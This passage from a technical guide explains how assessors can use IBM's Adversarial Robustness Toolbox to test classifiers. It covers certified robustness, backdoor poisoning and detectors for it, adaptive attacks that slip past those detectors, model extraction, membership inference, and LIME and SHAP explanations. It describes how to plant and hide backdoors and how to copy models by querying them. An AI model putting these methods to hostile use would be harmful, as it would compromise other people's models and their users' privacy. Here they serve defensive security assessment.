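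Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the assessor estimates a lower bound from samples. If the network is right on all 1,000 noisy copies and the assessor accepts a 0.1% risk of error, the bound is p_A ≥ 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, all of them right, the radius rises to about 1.9. The certificate is therefore true with high probability rather than certainty, and certifying a large radius takes a lot of computing.

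Smoothing also costs accuracy, because noise hides detail. These are the 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, with the best noise level they found for each radius:

| l2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly and can certify at a given radius. The base network has to classify noisy images well, so wrapping an ordinary network in ART's randomized smoothing estimator without retraining it will probably give poor results.

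### Interval bounds and tree ensembles

Other methods certify a model without adding noise. Interval methods use the range each feature can take within the budget to compute the range of every neuron, layer by layer. In the three-feature model with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, b between 0.1 and 0.3, and c between 0.3 and 0.5. The score then lies between 0.15 and 0.85, so no change within the budget can bring it to zero and flip the class.

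The ranges become too wide in deeper networks because the method doesn't account for dependencies between neurons. If two neurons always have the same value, and that value can vary by 0.2, their difference is always zero, but subtracting their ranges gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. A failed certification therefore doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists interval estimators, a related method called DeepZ, and training methods that make a network easier to certify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no method other than smoothing that could certify full-size ImageNet classifiers.

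ART verifies tree ensembles, such as random forests, with the clique method. Each leaf covers a box of possible inputs, so the verifier can look for combinations of leaves within the budget that would change the model's prediction. In a lending model, for example, one tree might subtract 2 points for incomes below 30,000 and another might subtract 3 for incomes above 40,000. The two worst cases add up to −5, but no applicant can trigger both. The clique method rules out such impossible combinations within small groups of trees, then adds up the groups' worst cases, so its result can still be too pessimistic.

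According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* page, the verifier returns an average robustness bound and a verification error at the chosen epsilon. The assessor should rescale the columns first, because otherwise an epsilon of 1 allows a change of one year in age but only one euro in income.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the norm and size it was calculated for. The marketplace's photos have 3,072 values each, so an l2 radius of 0.64 guarantees safety only against l-infinity changes of up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255. The threat model allows changes of up to 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 length of 1.74, well outside the radius, so the certificate doesn't show whether such a change would fool the network.

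Patches can fall even further outside the certified region. A sticker covering 8 by 8 pixels changes 192 values, and that change can have an l2 length of nearly 14, more than 20 times the certified radius. Cropping or rotating a photo can also move it far outside the region.

The guarantee does not cover poisoned training data. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, and a backdoored model's answer to an image with the trigger can be very stable even though the attacker chose it. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing to attackers who change training labels, but this requires a separate certificate.

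Certifying one model and deploying another is an avoidable mistake. The smoothing proof applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of a photo. If the marketplace certifies that version but runs the plain network because 1,000 predictions per photo are too slow, the deployed model has no certificate. The assessor should confirm which version is in service and what noise level and number of samples it uses.

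| Number | What it means | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical robustness | Average relative size of the changes that succeeded | Only alongside the attack's success rate |
| Loss sensitivity | Average steepness of the loss at the test inputs | To spot suspiciously small gradients |
| CLEVER | Estimated lower limit on the change needed, with no guarantee | With white-box access, after checking the gradients |
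| GREAT Score | Average confidence margin on generated images, rescaled | To screen models quickly before attacking them |
| Randomized smoothing radius | l2 change that provably can't alter the smoothed answer, with high probability | When the smoothed model is the one in service |
| Interval bounds | Proof that no change within the budget alters the answer, or no verdict | For small networks, or networks trained for certification |
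| Clique method | Proven lower limit on the change needed to fool a tree ensemble | For forests and boosted trees on sensibly scaled data |

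## Testing for poisoned data, model theft and privacy leaks

ART has tests for whether someone tampered with the training data, how easily a competitor could copy the model, and whether the model's outputs reveal who was in the training set. Robust accuracy and certificates don't address these risks because they cover only changes to a model's input. Each kind of test requires something different from the client.

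| Test | What the assessor needs | What ART returns |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning detection | The training data with its labels, and the network's internal activations | A list of suspect training records |
| Extraction | Query access, a supply of inputs and an untrained network | A trained copy of the model |
| Membership inference | Some records known to be in the training set and some known to be outside it | A guess or a score for each record |
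| Attribute inference | Training records with one value hidden | A guess at the hidden value |
| Model inversion | The network's gradients | A typical input for each class |

### Activation clustering

Suppose the marketplace trains its network on photos that sellers label. A dishonest seller could plant a backdoor by uploading photos of banned goods with a yellow sticker in the corner and labelling them as toys.

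Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, introduced a method for finding such photos and released it as part of ART. The network puts a real toy and a stickered banned item in the same class, but for different reasons. The difference should show up in the activations, which are the values that the network's neurons produce. The method has five steps:

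1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training photo through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time and reduce each photo's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Divide the class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each photo to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster contains poison.

The fifth step is the hardest, because k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide:

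- **Relative size.** Poison usually forms a small cluster, while a clean class tends to split more evenly.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well separated the two clusters are. A high score suggests two real groups.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The assessor retrains the network without the suspect cluster, then uses the new network to classify it. Clean photos mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the class they came from.

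Cluster size and silhouette scores can both fail to distinguish a poisoned class from a clean one. In the experiments, a poisoned class of warning signs split 29% to 71% and a clean class of handwritten fours split 30% to 70%, both with a silhouette score of 0.09. Reclassification did distinguish them, because the retrained network assigned the original label to 86% of the excluded fours but only 1% of the excluded warning signs. The drawback is that this method requires retraining the network.

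This sketch runs the method on the marketplace's training photos:

```python
from art.defences.detector.poison import ActivationDefence

defence = ActivationDefence(white_box, x_train, y_train_onehot)
report, is_clean = defence.detect_poison(
    nb_clusters=2, nb_dims=10, reduce="FastICA",
    cluster_analysis="silhouette-scores",
)                                      # is_clean: 1 = clean, 0 = suspect
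```

The assessor should set `cluster_analysis` explicitly. ART's default, `smaller`, marks the smaller cluster in every class as suspect, so even a clean dataset produces a long list of suspects.

In the original tests, with 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the network's own representation of the data separated poison from clean data with 99.97% accuracy. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and film reviews. Clustering the raw digit images instead gave 58.6%, so the high accuracy depends on using the network's representation.

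However, these tests used a lot of poisoned data, between 10% and 33% of a class. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not get a backdoor to work with 10% or less. But *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry give each training image an outlier score instead of sorting images into clusters. For each class, they subtract the average representation from every image's representation and find the direction in which the results vary most. An image's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. They remove the images with the highest scores and retrain the network.

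Suppose 95 clean images sit at 0 along that direction and 5 poisoned ones sit at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25. Real clean images are more spread out, and the method works only if the gap between the two groups is large compared with that spread.

The assessor has to guess the largest number of poisoned images a class might contain, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, the method removes 375 images from each of ten classes, even if nine of them are clean. ART's version, `SpectralSignatureDefense`, takes the guess as a fraction of each class, set by `expected_pp_poison`. The default of 0.33 flags about half of every class, so the assessor should choose a value that suits the threat model.

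Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images containing a trigger to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Before the defence, the trigger caused misclassification in between 74% and almost 100% of test images. One round of removal left at most 57 poisoned images, and often none. After retraining, the network's misclassification rate on triggered images was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained only on clean data.

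### Poison that does not stand apart

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around activation clustering without controlling the training process, but they called for more work on this. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, which announced the method's release, was more cautious about defences in general, warning that adversaries can bypass those they know about.

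Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found a way to keep poisoned images from forming a separate group, and it requires control of only a few training images. In the marketplace, the seller would upload some stickered photos of banned goods labelled as toys and others labelled correctly as banned. This prevents the separation because the network can't rely on the sticker alone and has to combine it with the rest of the photo.

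The correctly labelled photos also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger at test time. In one version, Qi and colleagues divided a trigger image into 16 pieces and blended a random half of them into each poisoned photo at 15% opacity. They then tested the model with the whole trigger at 20% opacity.

They compared this with older attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabelled or otherwise poisoned images, about 3% of the target class, not counting the correctly labelled extras. "Success" is the share of test images containing the trigger that the network put in the attacker's chosen class.

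| Attack | Success without a defence | Poison removed by activation clustering | Success afterwards | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 100% | 1.1% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 0% | 87.8% | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 33.3% | 62.2% | 94.4% | 40.8% |
| Adaptive blend | 76.5% | 0% | 76.0% | 13.3% | 62.0% |
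| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 0% | 97.5% | 10.0% | 93.1% |

Activation clustering found none of the poisoned data from the ordinary blended attack, which dates from 2017 and was not designed to evade it. An attacker may therefore get past the method without trying to.

Removing most of the poison may not stop the attack. Spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the clean-label poison, leaving about 8 of the 150 poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time. The assessor should retrain the model on the cleaned data and test the trigger again, instead of reporting only the share of poison found.

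False alarms are also a problem. When Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures on data with no poison, the method discarded 15% of it. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of images had silhouette scores at least as high as those of sets containing backdoor images.

The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when the attacker used 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. But other attacks also leave little separation between poisoned and clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test in which spectral signatures flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, whereas picking 135 at random would have caught about 17.

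An attacker who trains the model has even more freedom to evade detection. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) shows how they can add a term to the training objective that makes the model represent clean and backdoored inputs similarly. If a supplier provides both the model and the data, a negative result from either detector is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

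### Planting a backdoor on purpose

An outside tester who receives only the finished model can't run either detector, because both need the training data. One alternative is trigger synthesis, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign many different inputs to the same class. Explanations may also draw attention to a trigger, as a later section discusses.

If the client allows access to the training process, the assessor can plant a known backdoor and see whether the client's checks detect it. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, used ART to plant one in a classifier of German road signs. They poisoned half of the training data, targeting a single label. Accuracy was 94% on the original data and 6% on the poisoned data, and training with the attack took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer.

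This shows that ART can produce a working backdoor, but few real attackers control half of a training set. The study's summary score is also hard to use. Schröder and Breier subtract each of the poisoned model's metrics from 1, add up the results and report damage of 4.62. The four metrics they list give 3.89, and the maximum possible total is 4. Their advice against combining damage and attacker effort into one risk value is sensible because seconds, memory and attack steps have no common unit.

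A more useful test would plant the backdoor at several realistic rates, such as 0.3%, 1% and 5% of a class. At each rate, the assessor would record accuracy on clean photos, the share of poison the client's checks removed, and the trigger's success rate before and after retraining. The results would show how well the client's defences work, but not whether the existing training data is clean.

### Copying a model by querying it

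The version of ART that Nicolae and colleagues describe had no extraction or privacy attacks. IBM Research added both in version 1.4.

Some models are easy to copy. The three-feature model in the section on evasion attacks computes 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.7. If a service returns that score, a thief can query (0, 0, 0) and get −0.7, then query (1, 0, 0) and get 1.3. The difference, 2, is the weight of a. Two more queries give the weights of b and c, so the thief can copy the model exactly with four queries.

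Attackers usually copy a deep network differently, by sending it a large set of inputs, recording its answers, and training a new network on those pairs. ART's CopycatCNN and KnockoffNets attacks both do this, and KnockoffNets can also use earlier answers to choose the next queries. ART returns the trained copy but doesn't evaluate it, so the assessor has to measure its quality separately.

A copied model's accuracy and its agreement with the target can differ. Accuracy is the share of test photos that the copy classifies correctly. Agreement, often called fidelity, is the share on which the copy and the target give the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose each misclassifies 50 of 1,000 photos, so both are 95% accurate. If they give the same wrong answer on 20 photos and their other mistakes are on different photos, both are right on 920 and they agree on 94%. If they never misclassified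 the same photo, they would agree on 90%.

A competitor who wants a free product cares mainly about the copy's accuracy, but a seller who wants to prepare adversarial examples needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the target. The most direct test of the seller's copy is to run PGD on it and count how many of the resulting photos fool the original.

Agreement also needs a baseline. A network that the thief trains on public photos, without any queries, might agree with the target on 88% of photos. If the stolen copy agrees on 91%, the queries added only 3 percentage points. Rare classes can also inflate agreement. If a fraud detector approves 980 of 1,000 payments, a copy that approves everything agrees with it 98% of the time, so the assessor should report agreement for each class.

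The number of queries matters as much as the quality of the copy. A report on the marketplace might include a table like this one, with invented figures:

| Queries | Accounts needed at 500 uploads each | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 61% | 62% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 50,000 | 100 | 92% | 93% |

With these figures, a single seller could not steal a useful copy, but someone who can open 100 accounts could. The client can decide whether to limit accounts more strictly. The report should also state whether the target returned scores or only labels, where the query photos came from, and what the queries would cost at the service's normal price. If the assessor tried several settings and reported only the best copy, the query total should include the failed attempts, unless a real thief could have avoided them.

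### ART's privacy attacks

Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. For ART's main black-box attack, the assessor needs some records known to be in the training set and others known not to be. The attack trains a small model to tell the two groups apart using the target's outputs, then applies that model to other records.

The two groups have to come from the same population. If the members are customers from 2023 and the outsiders are customers from 2025, the attack may appear to detect membership when it has only learned to tell the years apart.

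ART also has an attack for services that return only a label. It uses HopSkipJump to measure how much a record has to change before its label changes, and predicts that the records needing the largest changes were in the training set. HopSkipJump usually takes about 24,000 queries per input, so testing 1,000 records could take 24 million queries.

ART's attribute inference attack trains a model to predict a record's missing value from its other features and the target model's output. The attack's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing from the other features alone. If an attacker can guess someone's salary band from their age and job 70% of the time, and adding the target's output raises this to 72%, the target contributed 2 percentage points. The assessor should also try the attack on people outside the training set. If it works equally well on them, the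 target's output reveals a general pattern about salaries rather than something the target memorised about one person.

Model inversion starts from a blank or average input and uses the model's gradients to adjust it repeatedly, raising the model's confidence in one class. NIST's *Resources*, a directory of privacy tools, lists ART's version as a white-box attack on neural networks. ART does not measure how closely the result resembles real training records, so the assessor has to judge the resemblance or choose a measure for it.

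### IBM's test on the Adult data

IBM Research demonstrated membership inference on a random forest trained on Adult, a US census dataset that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The test compared an undefended forest with forests protected in two ways:

- **Anonymisation** makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. IBM Research used k = 50 and the stronger k = 100.
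- **Differential privacy** adds randomness to training so that no single record can change the model much. Its strength is also called epsilon, but this epsilon has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. Smaller values give more privacy, and IBM Research used 10 and 1.

Both defences made the attack less successful. The forest's test accuracy was 81% with k = 100 and 79% with an epsilon of 1, which IBM Research describes as a minimal reduction. However, a model that predicted the lower income group for everyone in the Adult dataset would be right about 76% of the time, so a fall of a few points is a substantial share of the forest's advantage over that model.

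The two epsilons also differ more than they seem to. Standard differential privacy guarantees that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

where the true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of outsiders that it wrongly calls members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an epsilon of 1 limits any attack to finding 0.27% of members. With an epsilon of 10, the formula gives a limit of over 2,000%, which is no limit at all. The weaker setting may still help in practice, but only a test can show that.

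IBM Research measured the attack by its accuracy, precision and recall, averaged over everyone in the test. Averages like these can hide serious leaks.

### Why average accuracy hides the people at risk

Suppose an attack identifies 1% of a model's training records with certainty and guesses on everything else. On a test set made up of half training records and half other records, it is right about 50.5% of the training records and 50% of the others, so its accuracy is 50.25%. If the training set holds records from 10,000 patients, the attack has exposed 100 of them, even though its accuracy is barely better than chance.

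*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument with a similar example and recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This shows how many of the people in the training data an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging almost no one outside it.

A simple membership inference attack labels a record as part of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attack was about 60% accurate overall, but it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most certain. It was good at recognising images that were not in the training data, because a high loss almost always means that the model never trained on the image, but it could not reliably identify any that were.

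The trouble is that some records are easy whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), allows for this by working out what to expect for each record:

1. Train many "shadow" models similar to the target, half of them with the record in the training data and half without it.
2. Record each shadow model's confidence in the record's correct label, converted to a logit.
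3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
4. Query the target, and divide the height of the "in" curve at the target's logit by the height of the "out" curve.

For one record, the shadow models might have an average confidence score of 6 when they trained on it and 2 when they did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model's score is 5, the likelihood ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easier record, the averages might be 7 and 6.5, with the same standard deviation. If the target's score is 7, the ratio is only 1.13. A simple loss threshold would wrongly favour the easier record because the target is more confident about it.

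These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An earlier attack that targets only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on unusual records has the lowest accuracy in the table, yet it is far more dangerous than the loss threshold.

Even a 0.1% false positive rate can be too high if members are rare. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training set. At LiRA's rates, the attack correctly identifies about 8 members but also flags about 10 outsiders, so most of the people it flags are not members. If the list had equal numbers of members and outsiders, nearly 99% of those flagged would be members.

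### What ART measures, and what to add

ART's label-only attack has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues describe. It sets its threshold to maximise accuracy, according to ART's *membership inference* page. ART does not appear to include LiRA as a ready-made attack, although it has a tool for training shadow models. The open-source toolkit sacroml includes LiRA.

The assessor can still apply the low-false-positive criterion to any ART attack that returns a score. Recent versions have a function for this, `get_roc_for_fpr`, but a few lines of code also do it:

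```python
from art.attacks.inference.membership_inference import (
    MembershipInferenceBlackBox,
)

attack = MembershipInferenceBlackBox(white_box, attack_model_type="rf")
attack.fit(members_1, y_members_1, outsiders_1, y_outsiders_1)

p_in = attack.infer(members_2, y_members_2, probabilities=True)[:, -1]
p_out = attack.infer(outsiders_2, y_outsiders_2, probabilities=True)[:, -1]

threshold = np.quantile(p_out, 0.999)
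print("members found at 0.1% false positives:", np.mean(p_in > threshold))
```

Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% requires many people whose records weren't in the training data. With 1,000 of them, 0.1% is one person, and the result depends heavily on who that person is. With 10,000 it is ten people, which is still not many. If ART's standard attack performs poorly, that doesn't mean the model is safe, because LiRA might find members that the standard attack misses.

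LiRA takes much more computing. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or roughly a day on one machine. A client's model might take a week to train, which would make training 256 copies impractical. An "offline" version of LiRA takes less computing. It uses only shadow models that never trained on the records in question, so the assessor can reuse them for new records. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

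In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier evaluations of LiRA often overstated the privacy risk by running the attack on models that were overconfident about their training data. They found that LiRA is less effective against models trained in more realistic ways.

LiRA's success has been found to be closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on test data and its loss on training data. A model with a test loss of 0.30 and a training loss of 0.02 has a ratio of 15, and probably leaks more than one with losses of 0.30 and 0.25, whose ratio is 1.2. An assessor can calculate this ratio in minutes, without running an attack, and use it to decide whether to train shadow models. Both losses are averages over many records, so a low ratio doesn't rule out a leak about a few unusual people.

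At a very low false-positive rate, LiRA can identify considerably different people from one run to the next, but Jebreel and colleagues found that the ranking of records by risk was more stable. An assessor who wants to tell a client which records are most exposed should therefore repeat the attack with new shadow models and report the records that rank near the top each time.

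## How LIME and SHAP compute an explanation

The three-feature model from the section on evasion attacks computes the score 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.7, which is 0.5 for the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). For this input, LIME can return 2, −1 and 0.5, while SHAP returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0 if the background data average (0.3, 0.5, 0.4). Both results are correct, but they measure different things. LIME's numbers are slopes, which give the change in the score per unit change in each feature. SHAP divides the difference between this score and the score for the average input among the features.

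### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME approximates the model near one input with a surrogate, a linear model simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that needs only the ability to query the model:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. Write 1 for a part that is present and 0 for one that is absent, so the original input is a row of ones.
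2. Make many altered copies by switching off a random number of randomly chosen parts.
3. Query the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the results, using at most K parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z is an altered copy and z′ is its row of ones and zeros. The term Ω penalises complexity. It is zero for a surrogate that uses up to K parts and infinite for one that uses more. The weight is

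π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance from the original input x, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.

Suppose a spam filter gives a message a spam probability of 0.9, and the two words being examined are "free" and "prize". The weights below assume a kernel that halves the weight of a copy of the message for each word missing from it.

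| Words kept | Filter's output | Weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| free | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| prize | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The best linear fit gives "free" a coefficient of 0.33 and "prize" 0.13. It can't match the filter exactly, because "prize" raises the filter's output only when "free" is also present, and a sum of two separate effects can't represent that. For the original message, the surrogate's output is 0.88, compared with the filter's 0.90.

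Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. The choice of input parts can also rule out a good explanation. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photos as retro, the presence or absence of patches cannot express that rule.

### What "absent" means

For text, an absent word is one that LIME has deleted, and with a plain word count this removes every occurrence.

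For images, the parts are super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the absent super-pixels, whereas *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME as replacing them with an average of neighbouring pixels. In the LIME package, the `hide_color` setting controls the replacement, but its documentation entry is only "TODO". The replacement colour can determine whether a backdoor trigger shows up in the explanation. If a plain yellow sticker is replaced with its own average colour, it stays yellow, the model's output doesn't change, and the sticker's attribution is close to zero. Replacing it with grey would remove the trigger.

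There is no obvious way to leave a column out of a table, so LIME gives the column a new value. For a categorical column such as "country", LIME draws values in proportion to how often they appear in the training data, and counts the column as present if the new value matches the original. For a numerical column, LIME by default divides the training values into quartiles, four bins that each hold a quarter of the data, and counts the column as present if the new value falls in the same bin as the original.

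This discretisation changes the meaning of the result. In the three-feature model, suppose the training values of b are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The input's value of 0.2 lies in the lowest quartile, which runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and averages 0.2. The other three quartiles average 0.6. Because the score falls by 1 for each unit of b, being in the lowest quartile raises it by about 0.4. LIME therefore reports about +0.4 for "b is at most 0.3", although the slope of b is −1. Someone who read the +0.4 as a slope would wrongly expect the score to rise with b.

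### Defaults in the LIME package

The package has different defaults for tables and images:

| Setting | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies per explanation | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine |
| Parts in the explanation | At most 10 | In effect, all |
| Class explained | Class 1 | The five with the highest scores |

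For a table classifier with ten classes, LIME explains the class with index 1 by default, even if the model chose class 7. Setting `top_labels=1` makes LIME explain the class that the model chose.

The default kernel for tables is also wide. With discretisation on, a copy whose values all fall outside their original bins is at distance √M, where M is the number of columns. The kernel width is 0.75√M, so the paper's formula still gives this copy a weight of exp(−1/0.5625), or 0.17. Even the most heavily altered copies therefore influence the fit, and the explanation is less local than the method's name suggests.

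With discretisation off, LIME draws numerical values around the average of the training data, not around the input. If a model had one column and the input lay three standard deviations above average, only about 114 of the 5,000 copies would fall within one standard deviation of the input. This matters in security work because suspicious records are often unusual. Setting `sample_around_instance=True` centres the copies on the input.

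The package also fits the surrogate differently from the 2016 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the K parts with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fitted those parts by least squares. The package adds parts one at a time if the explanation has six or fewer, and otherwise picks those with the largest weights. By default, it then fits the chosen parts with ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly.

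LIME returns the coefficients, the surrogate's output for the input, and the surrogate's R², which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs on the altered copies that the surrogate accounts for. If R² is 0.2, the surrogate leaves most of that variation unexplained, so its coefficients deserve little trust.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Features are added one at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order.

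The two words in the spam message can be added in two orders. Adding "free" first raises the output from 0.5 to 0.7, and then adding "prize" raises it to 0.9. Adding "prize" first changes nothing, and then adding "free" raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9. The average contribution of "free" is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3, and that of "prize" is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1.

With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

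φ_i = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties:

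- **Local accuracy:** the attributions and the base value, which is the output with no features present, add up to the model's output. For the message, 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9.
- **Missingness:** an absent feature gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's coefficients for the same message add up to 0.47, but the two words together raise the output by only 0.4. Local accuracy is a difference between SHAP and the original LIME, according to *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022).

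Consistency is less intuitive, and older methods for decision trees lack it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small models of disease risk. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same but adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. An older method, Saabas, follows the tree from top to bottom and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, it credits cough with 40 points in model A but only 25 in model B, because model B's tree splits on cough first. Cough matters more in model B, and its Shapley value rises accordingly, from 30 to 35.

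The proof shows that, for a given definition of "absent", no other additive method has all three properties, but it doesn't show that the definition suits the assessor's question.

### Background data and the base value

Most models can't process an input with missing features, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from the background data. To calculate v(S), it keeps the input's own values for the features in S, takes the rest from a background row, and queries the model. It repeats this for every background row and averages the outputs.

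Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. If the only known feature is "age 6", v(S) is the model's average output over records of six-year-olds. Such averages are hard to estimate, so the usual approximation treats features as independent and takes the missing values from all the background rows. This can produce impossible records, such as a six-year-old with an accountant's salary.

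In the three-feature model, the background means of a, b and c are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so the base value is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.4. Changing a from its background mean to its actual value, 0.6, raises the score by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The same change for b lowers it by 0.3, which raises the score by 0.3. The value of c already equals its background mean, so it contributes 0. The order in which the features are changed makes no difference in a linear model, and the total is −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5.

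A feature's attribution in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its background mean. Lundberg and Lee give this rule, but their formula sets the base value to the intercept alone, which is −0.7 here. That would make the total 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the base value must also include the sum of each weight times its feature's background mean.

An assessor who chose (0.6, 0.2, 0) as the only background row would get a base value of 0.3 and attributions of 0, 0 and 0.2. Readers therefore can't interpret a SHAP result unless the report identifies the background data. A later section covers how much explanations vary with this choice.

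### Slopes and contributions for the same input

This table sets the two explanations side by side. The LIME column assumes no discretisation and no ridge penalty.

| Feature | Value | Background mean | LIME slope | SHAP attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

LIME recovers the slopes exactly because every altered copy lies on the same plane, so the weights and the kernel width have no effect. LIME and SHAP give b opposite signs because raising b would lower the score, but this input's below-average b has raised it. Like the ordinary words in the first section's spam filter, c has an attribution of zero but can still change the score.

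Changing a column's units changes its LIME slope but not its SHAP attribution. If column *a* were measured in hundredths, its value would be 60 and its slope 0.02, but its SHAP attribution would still be 0.6. Comparing LIME slopes across columns therefore makes sense only if a unit means something similar in each one.

This sketch reproduces both results, given an array `background` whose columns average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4:

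```python
import numpy as np
import shap
from lime.lime_tabular import LimeTabularExplainer
from sklearn.linear_model import LinearRegression

def score(rows):
    return 2*rows[:, 0] - rows[:, 1] + 0.5*rows[:, 2] - 0.7

x = np.array([0.6, 0.2, 0.4])

lime_explainer = LimeTabularExplainer(
    background, mode="regression",
    discretize_continuous=False, random_state=0,
)
result = lime_explainer.explain_instance(
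    x, score, num_features=3,
    model_regressor=LinearRegression(),   # no ridge penalty
)
weights = dict(result.as_map()[1])
print([weights[i] / background[:, i].std() for i in range(3)])

mean_row = background.mean(axis=0, keepdims=True)
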